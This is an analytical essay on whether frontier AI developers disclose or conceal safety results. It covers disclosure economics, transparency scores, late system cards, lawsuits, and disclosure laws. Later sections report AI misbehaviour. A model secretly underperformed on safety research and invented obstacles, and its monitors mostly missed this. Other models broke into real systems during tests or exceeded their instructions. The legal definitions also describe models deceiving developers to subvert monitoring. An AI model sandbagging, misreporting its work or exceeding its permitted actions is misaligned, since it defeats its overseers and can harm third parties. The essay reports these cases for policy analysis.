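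Let scores again be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let p be the probability that a developer has test results. Publishing is now free. A developer with results publishes them if they are above a cutoff, t, and otherwise pretends to have none. Customers who meet silence have to average over two groups:

- Developers without results make up a share 1 − p of the total, and their models average 50.
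- Developers hiding results make up a share p × t/100, and their models average t/2.

A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the value customers put on silence must equal t:

t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

Solving this gives t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). If p is 50 per cent, the cutoff is about 41. Among 100 developers, 50 would then have no results and an average score of 50, and about 21 would be hiding scores that average about 21. Together, these silent developers average about 41, which matches the cutoff.

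| Chance that a developer has results | Cutoff below which it hides them | Share of all developers hiding results | Share of silent developers hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 9% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, silence looks more suspicious, so developers with middling scores start to publish. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that a sender who is more likely to have information discloses more of it. But the number of developers hiding results barely changes as the share that test rises from 50 to 90 per cent, because more developers have bad results to hide. The results that stay hidden are the worst ones, which a regulator would most want to see.

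Proof that a particular developer ran a particular test has a much stronger effect than a general rise in testing, because it raises p to 100 per cent for that test and reduces the cutoff to zero. Customers are probably right to assume that every frontier developer tests its models somehow. But they can't tell whether a developer that published ten results also ran an eleventh test and withheld a bad result. A complete list of the tests a developer ran, even without the results, would let readers treat each missing result as bad news.

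Someone has to check that a developer's list of its safety tests is complete. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), companies that haven't tested their products would like to prove it, so that buyers don't confuse them with companies hiding bad results. The paper assumes that a private auditor couldn't certify that a company hasn't tested, because the auditor couldn't discover what the company knows. A state has a better chance, since it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath.

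### The incentive not to test

A legislature could require developers to publish every result they have. That would stop them from hiding results, but it would also make results less valuable to them.

In the 50 per cent case above, a developer that tests its model and is allowed to keep the result quiet receives the model's true score if that is above 41, and 41 if it isn't. This averages about 59, or 17 points more than the 41 it would get without testing. If the law instead makes the developer publish whatever it finds, customers value an untested model at 50, because they know its developer isn't hiding anything. A tested model gets its true score, which also averages 50. The test therefore adds nothing to expected sales, and a developer that has to pay for it would do better not to run it.

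Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion in a fuller model, in which companies set their own prices. In that model, a test is valuable to a company even when disclosure is compulsory, because the company can adjust its price to the result. But the test is always more valuable when disclosure is voluntary, because a company with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one that hasn't tested. More companies therefore test under voluntary disclosure, though either rule can turn out better for society.

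This argument for voluntary disclosure, however, depends on testing that produces good news. When companies test more, more of them learn that their products are safer than buyers feared and say so, and buyers then purchase things they would wrongly have avoided. For a frontier model, the most valuable information is usually that it is more dangerous than people thought, and a voluntary rule lets the company keep that to itself.

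Economists also disagree about how much testing companies would do if left alone. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate what they are selling, and concluded that sellers should have to disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, however, argues that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more than buyers before they investigate, as they often do. AI developers are usually in this position. Their engineers may well suspect a problem before anyone runs a formal test, and a company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to avoid documenting it.

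Developers do have other reasons to test. They can't repair a fault they haven't found, and a model that fails often will lose customers whatever the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell leave this out, since testing in their analysis measures a risk but doesn't help to reduce it. The omission matters a lot for everyday faults, but less for a rare and severe danger that may never show up while the company is selling the model.

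The usual remedy is to pair a duty to report with a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could control testing perfectly, it should make companies disclose everything. But regulators don't know enough to specify the right tests. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and didn't require tests of how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to test whether a mattress resisted a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke was poisonous.

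A list of compulsory AI tests would have similar gaps, and new gaps would probably appear faster because models gain new abilities every few months. A broader duty to look for severe risks would cover more, but it would let the developer decide what counts as looking. Regulators could combine the two by naming a few compulsory tests and requiring each developer to explain what else it tested and what it chose not to test.

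Liability doesn't always remove these incentives. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a negligence rule leads companies to take proper care in making the product. This protects them from liability, so they have the same reasons as before to hide results and avoid tests. Under strict liability, buyers know that the company will compensate them for any harm, so they don't need to know the risk, and compulsory disclosure makes no difference. These results assume that victims can prove what caused the harm and that the company can afford to pay.

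### Whether hiding a fault pays

A duty to report works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. Suppose a developer finds a serious fault a week before a launch, and reporting it would delay the launch by a month and cost $20 million in profit. The maximum fine is $1 million, as it is for each violation of California's SB 53. If the developer has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine is $250,000, so it gains $19.75 million on average by hiding the fault.

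Better detection alone can't fix this, because even a developer certain to be caught would be fined only $1 million. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to deter concealment. Fines for separate violations add up, but it would take more than 80 violations to reach that amount.

Besides fines, a company faces other people's reactions to a safety problem, and they may react more strongly if they learn that the company hid it.

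| Who reacts | If the developer reports the fault | If it hides the fault and is found out |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Some wait for a repair or try a rival | More leave, because they doubt its other claims |
| People the model harms | They may use the report in a lawsuit | They can show that the company knew, which may increase damages |
| Staff | Some resent the delay or the fall in the value of their shares | Some resign, or take other evidence to a regulator |
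| Investors | The share price may fall | It may fall further, and shareholders may sue for being misled |

Suppose that reporting the fault would also lose the developer $10 million in sales, so hiding it saves $30 million in total. Exposure would cost the developer $150 million in lawsuits and lost business, plus the $1 million fine. Hiding the fault now pays only if the chance of exposure is below about 20 per cent (30 divided by 151). The fine is less than 1 per cent of the deterrent. These figures are invented, but a small fine would add about as little deterrence in most realistic cases.

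Investors can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to hide safety problems. In a share sale as large as Anthropic's, a 0.1 per cent fall in the offer price would cost the company about $81 million. A company about to sell shares therefore has a strong reason to hold back bad news for a few weeks, though the shareholders it misled could later sue over large losses.

Whether a developer gains by hiding a fault depends heavily on the chance of exposure, which is hard to estimate and varies from fault to fault. Investigators may trace a hidden fault if it causes an accident, but otherwise outsiders may never hear of it. An executive can therefore hide a fault and hope that nothing happens, especially if an accident would probably come after they have left. Whistleblowers and outside auditors matter because they can expose a fault before it does damage.

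Kartik and colleagues treat such risks as a cost of concealment. Their example is Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. In the earlier model, if half of developers have test results and hiding them carries a cost equivalent to 10 points, the cutoff for hiding results falls from 41 to about 32. The cost has to reach 50 points to make even the worst developer publish, because that developer scores 0 and customers would otherwise assume the average score of 50.

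Raising the penalty for concealment doesn't always increase disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024), which models how the risk of lawsuits affects what companies reveal over time, finds that small increases in legal charges can reduce voluntary disclosure, while large enough charges improve it. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation for concealment worry less about a company's silence. A legislature that compromises on a token penalty may therefore get less disclosure than it had before.

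Penalties also affect how a developer responds to outside evaluators. Kartik and colleagues find that a developer discloses more when someone else is also examining its model only if concealing information costs more than disclosing it. In that case, a developer at the cutoff between disclosing and staying silent knows that its model is worse than its silence suggests. It expects the evaluator's findings to lower people's opinion of the model towards the truth, so it gains less by keeping quiet. If disclosure is more expensive, a developer at the cutoff has a better model than its silence suggests. It can save money by letting the evaluator correct the impression, so it discloses less. Outside evaluation and serious penalties for concealment therefore reinforce each other, and a government that funds evaluation without such penalties may get less disclosure than it hoped for.

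### How people respond to disclosure and silence in experiments

The models assume that buyers reason carefully about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it, and another guessed what it was. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback, and the informed players predicted this accurately on average. Customers of AI companies seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a developer left out of a system card.

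Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, studied how people use disclosures about AI. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each, ten in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in photographs, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Some systems were "lemons", the economists' term for bad products that buyers can't distinguish from good ones. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

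The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which exposed two-thirds of the lemons but made the rest look as accurate as the good systems. There were six groups of 50, one for each combination. A seventh group, of 30 people, faced nine lemons and also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which was enough to identify the one good system.

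The accuracy score didn't significantly change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. It helped them get about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten when there were three lemons, and about 0.8 more when there were six. Participants moved from bad systems to good ones, which gives some support to Bommasani and colleagues' hope that careful companies would gain from disclosure.

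When nine of the systems were lemons, the accuracy score brought no significant gain. Three lemons shared a high score with the only good system, so even somebody who used the scores perfectly had a three-in-four chance of picking a lemon. Participants would have done better answering for themselves, but with names or accuracy scores alone they handed over about a third of their decisions to the systems. A system card that reports a model's best results and omits its worst could mislead readers in a similar way.

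Full disclosure brought the largest improvement, about three more correct answers in every ten than with names alone. But these participants handed over only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, although they could see which system was right nine times out of ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have trusted their own judgement too much, wanted to stay in control or worried about hidden problems.

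The experiment tests how buyers use information, not whether sellers would provide it. The researchers simulated the AI systems, reported their scores truthfully, and told participants how often a lemon would have a high score. Real developers can choose which results to publish, and their customers don't know how often a good score is misleading. The experiment also measured accuracy, which is easier to judge than safety. Erlei and colleagues expect that people might underestimate safety risks even under full disclosure.

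### When the harm falls on other people

Participants in that experiment paid for their own mistakes, and the harm in Polinsky and Shavell's model also falls on the buyer. Much of the worst harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought it. Suppose an AI model creates $100 of expected harm per customer, $10 to the customer and $90 to other people. A selfish customer who knew this would pay only $10 less for the model. Unravelling would still push the developer to reveal the $10, but customers' choices would give it almost no reason to reveal or reduce the other $90.

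Some customers may even prefer a more dangerous model. A test result showing that a model can write working exploits would alarm the owners of vulnerable servers but could attract a buyer who wants to break into them.

Strict liability to everyone a model harms would make the developer count the other $90 too, but only up to what it can pay. A company with $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could compensate its victims for at most a tenth of their losses. For harms on that scale, it would have too little reason to take care even if every victim sued and won.

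Economic theory therefore predicts that developers will be more open about faults that annoy their customers, such as wrong answers and unfinished tasks, than about faults that endanger other people, unless hiding those dangers would bring serious consequences from a regulator, a court or their own staff.

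## What frontier developers have published and withheld

The published record fits the economic prediction that developers will say less about dangers to third parties than about faults that annoy customers. It is much weaker evidence that developers deliberately hide those dangers. Proving concealment requires showing that a company knew of a problem and kept quiet to protect its business, but public documents usually show only that information is missing.

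### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, is the latest edition of a yearly study by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four cover what went into a company's flagship model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its use after release. The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then dispute the results or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

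The 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Among the leading closed developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and its sharp drop in 2025 may partly reflect changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and 55 were completely new. The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored a different set of companies. The tougher test could easily explain Anthropic's fall of five points. The falls of 29 points at Meta and 37 at Mistral are harder to explain that way, because their rivals faced the same indicators. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its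 training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies were much more willing to publish their models' capabilities than their risks. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. The index suggests that companies favor capability results because they help sell a model, while risk results could encourage lawsuits. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask about them.

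A low score doesn't establish a motive, because a company loses the same point whether it hid a risk test or never ran one. IBM may also have had less to lose by being open, since it put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, far less than a frontier model costs.

### Whether open developers disclose more

The five companies with open-weight flagships scored an average of about 50 on the index, and the eight with closed ones averaged about 35. IBM accounts for most of that gap, and without it the open group's average falls to about 39. The three best-known open developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged only 30.

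The table shows the share of indicators that each of seven companies satisfied in four areas. Each area has four to seven indicators, so a single disclosure can change a score by 14 to 25 percentage points.

| Developer | Flagship model | Basic facts about the model | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Meta | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
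| DeepSeek | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Open | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Google | Closed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 43% |

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored well on basic facts such as a model's size and architecture. They gave up little by disclosing these, since anyone who downloads the weights can work out most of them. They scored worse than OpenAI and Anthropic on risks and safeguards, though outsiders can at least run the missing tests on an open model themselves. The scores cover models that were current in May 2025. They leave out Moonshot, and also Zhipu, which didn't reply to the researchers.

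### What safety frameworks promise

A safety framework could make concealment easier to detect, because outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) assessed the commitments in twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

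A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to an impossible test, although the standards of mature industries are demanding for a young one.

Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For the danger of a model escaping human control, they mostly described research they hoped to do. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

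The study assesses what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. Vague wording is still relevant to a charge of concealment, because if a framework says a company "may consider" pausing development, nobody can later prove that the company broke its word by continuing. Some companies also weakened commitments without logging the changes or clearly explaining them. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders then can't easily tell a sensible revision from backing away from a commitment.

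### Late and missing system cards

Several developers have released a model first and its safety document later, or not at all. OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August, after researchers at rival companies criticised the omission.

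The practice continued into 2026 and isn't limited to closed developers. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro without a technical report in October 2026.

None of these cases proves that a developer was hiding a bad result. Haste explains most of them at least as well, since companies were releasing models every few weeks and a careful report takes time to write. But if Google had finished its safety tests by 25 March, as it said, it could have published the main results that day. The GPT-4.1 case shows a different weakness in voluntary publication, which is that OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier models and therefore needed a system card.

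### Agreements that silenced former staff

The best-documented attempt by a frontier developer to suppress criticism became public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*) that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth.

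Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that contained similar terms. Within days, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released former employees from it, unless the clause was mutual.

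These agreements show intent more clearly than any gap in a system card, but they covered all criticism, so they don't prove that OpenAI had a particular danger to hide. They probably made any such danger harder for outsiders to discover, because former employees are among the few people who know what a company's managers were told. Some whistleblower laws now protect staff who report serious risks, but a threat to their savings can keep them quiet even if a court would never enforce it.

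### Florida's allegations

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, is the most detailed public accusation that a frontier developer ignored internal warnings. The state accuses them of wrongs including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraud, and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged some users to harm themselves and helped others plan violence while OpenAI advertised it as safe for teenagers.

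According to the complaint, OpenAI moved the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut safety testing from months to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. The state also alleges that in December 2022 he told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it hadn't approved all of them. According to the state, OpenAI also promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, but gave it 1 to 2 per cent.

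Much of this comes from press reports, especially a *New Yorker* article of April 2026 that drew on more than a hundred interviews. Some of it has firmer support, such as former board member Tasha McCauley's court testimony that the board had little confidence it was receiving honest information. Other parts look weaker when checked against the original source. The complaint quotes a member of OpenAI's testing team as saying that the GPT-4o tests were "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The *Washington Post*, which first reported those remarks in July 2024, also reported that the same person thought a week had been enough to complete the tests. OpenAI told the newspaper that it hadn't cut corners.

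Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. The company responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). This response addresses the allegations about children more than those about overruled staff.

If Florida proves its account of the GPT-4o launch, it will have shown that OpenAI acted hastily and chose to override warnings. To prove deception, it must also show that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was adequate when it knew otherwise. The state alleges this, and litigation may give it access to the internal messages and test records that could settle the point.

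As part of the state's evidence that OpenAI knew of the dangers, the Florida Attorney General quotes the company's own published 2023 report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The quotation helps to prove that OpenAI knew of the dangers, but it weakens the claim that the company hid them, at least from people who read technical reports.

### Bad news that developers published themselves

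OpenAI has disclosed at least one embarrassing fault in its own models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing the work as safety research in one version and as research to improve capabilities in the other. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

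The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI said the model would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap had grown during one stage of training, but the company couldn't find the exact cause. These admissions are damaging for a business that sells models to do unsupervised work and relies on them for its own research. They are less damaging than they might be because few customers use Astra for safety research, and OpenAI had announced the model in September, well before the report appeared.

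Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a rare account of a company finding a safety incident that its own search had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found the three break-ins by its models that it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set they had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. In all four incidents, the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

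Anthropic's account suggests that it did not know about the January break-in before August, and its decision to report the fourth case supports that account. But it found the case more than six months after the event, because an outside reviewer had asked for records. An outsider who learned of the break-in before August might reasonably have accused the company of concealing it.

In another incident, the developer had less control over the news. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs of a security test, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. A government tester that can publish its own findings doesn't have to rely on the developer to disclose them.

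### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. It also includes several unflattering episodes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among the report's topics a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and a production run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

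Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the longer internal version. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, covers the danger that models would pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Models are improving quickly, so the researchers' main reason for agreeing may not hold for long.

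The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the omission gave ordinary readers too favourable a picture of an important safeguard. There may be a good security reason for the omission, because an attacker or a future model could learn from examples of what the monitoring misses. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither. Readers still do not know how much weaker the monitoring is than it looked.

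The review was fairly light and relied on a single document. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for a second review, on AI-automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

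Outside access has grown during the year. In March, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR, 2026). In May, METR published two versions of a review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report it was reviewing (METR, 2026). According to 春夏冬 (2026), six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team from October, and Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis, though it could redact non-public information.

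*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism describes METR's powers fairly, but METR has published conclusions that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, so the access has been useful even though METR has no authority over Anthropic.

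### How to tell concealment from other explanations

The same gap in a public document can have several causes, which leave different traces in a company's records.

| Explanation | What the records would show | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody had seen the problem, and the company reported it soon after finding it | Anthropic's fourth break-in |
| Haste | Short or unfinished tests, or finished tests that nobody had written up | Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card |
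| Security | The missing details would help an attacker, and a trusted outsider has seen them | The monitoring examples left out of Anthropic's report |
| Commercial secrecy | The missing details would help a rival, whether or not they reveal a danger | Anthropic's redactions from METR's study of AI-accelerated research |
| Concealment | Managers knew of a danger and chose silence to protect sales or reputation | Florida's allegations, if proved |

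The explanations can overlap. A manager who cuts testing to a week to avoid delaying the launch is acting in haste, but may also prefer not to know what a longer test would find. None of the cases with firm evidence shows a developer hiding a specific, known danger to protect its profits. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer that successfully hid a danger would leave the same public record as one with nothing to hide.

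Timing and consistency are two of the better clues to why a company withheld information. If a company learns of a fault in June, launches in July and reports the fault in November, ignorance doesn't explain the delay. A company that cites security to withhold its failures but publishes equally sensitive details of its successes probably has another motive.

METR's terms with developers suggest a way to test a developer's claim that material must be withheld for security, without publishing that material. A reviewer sees what was redacted and may tell the public whether it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint report on four developers, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. METR couldn't say the same of its November study of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic. Such statements are limited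 by the reviewer's access, since METR can't assess documents it wasn't shown.

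## What the disclosure laws require and what they leave out

METR can review only what a developer agrees to show it, and disclosure laws are meant to give the developer less choice about what to reveal. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one for frontier models, and the European Union covers these models in its AI Act. The state laws mostly require a company to report an incident only after a model has injured someone or done enormous damage. The European law applies to less severe harm but mainly covers models that a company has put on the market. If a model used only inside a company does moderate damage, the company may not have to report it under any of the four laws.

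### Who has to disclose

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It also takes effect in January 2027, but companies have another year before they need a safety framework or an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

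The three laws share most of their definitions, which come from the California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but amended its law to use revenue, as California does (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

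The EU has no revenue test and a lower computing threshold. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under the strictest rules, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

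Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a developer can use distillation to build a capable model with fairly little of it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

A company that crosses the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must still report incidents in California. However, the act's fines apply only to large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to report. None of the state definitions excludes foreign developers, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The EU requires foreign providers of these models to appoint a representative in Europe, which at least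 gives regulators someone to contact.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; some summaries of safety documents |
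| Reported in confidence | Incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Incidents; full safety documents |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice |
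| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration | Attorney general | European Commission |

The New York details come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the one the governor signed. Greenberg Traurig's summary of the signed law, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches the engrossed version on audits.

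The fines differ far more than the duties do. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3 per cent would be €600 million. The state fines would be a minor expense for the same company unless it committed hundreds of violations.

The differences between the states may matter less in practice. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If so, from January 2027 those companies will follow a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, even in California.

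### What companies have to publish

All three states require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its own use of its models. California asks how a developer "approaches" these topics, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A vague framework might therefore satisfy California but not New York. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make in applying its law.

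A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. This should end the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues found, at least for the companies covered.

Large developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, a developer that published its system card three weeks after releasing a covered model would have violated it. The law doesn't count a release whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which may create a loophole. A company could call a public preview an evaluation, though the argument would be weak if thousands of customers were using the preview for ordinary work.

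The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but only those assessments "conducted pursuant to" the company's framework. If the company runs a test outside the framework and gets a bad result, the reporting rule doesn't clearly require it to publish that result. The laws do forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that omitted the result and called the model safe could still break the law. It would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

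Under the European system, companies disclose more to the regulator but less to the public. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the accompanying code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, companies send the AI Office their full framework and a detailed report on each model, and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with Article 55.

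### What counts as a reportable incident

The three states use almost the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
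4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

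Under this definition, a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of the most capable model, and the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. If an AI agent did $200 million of damage to a bank's systems, that would probably not qualify either. A regulator might argue that the second category includes smaller harms from an event that could have been catastrophic, but the wording is ambiguous.

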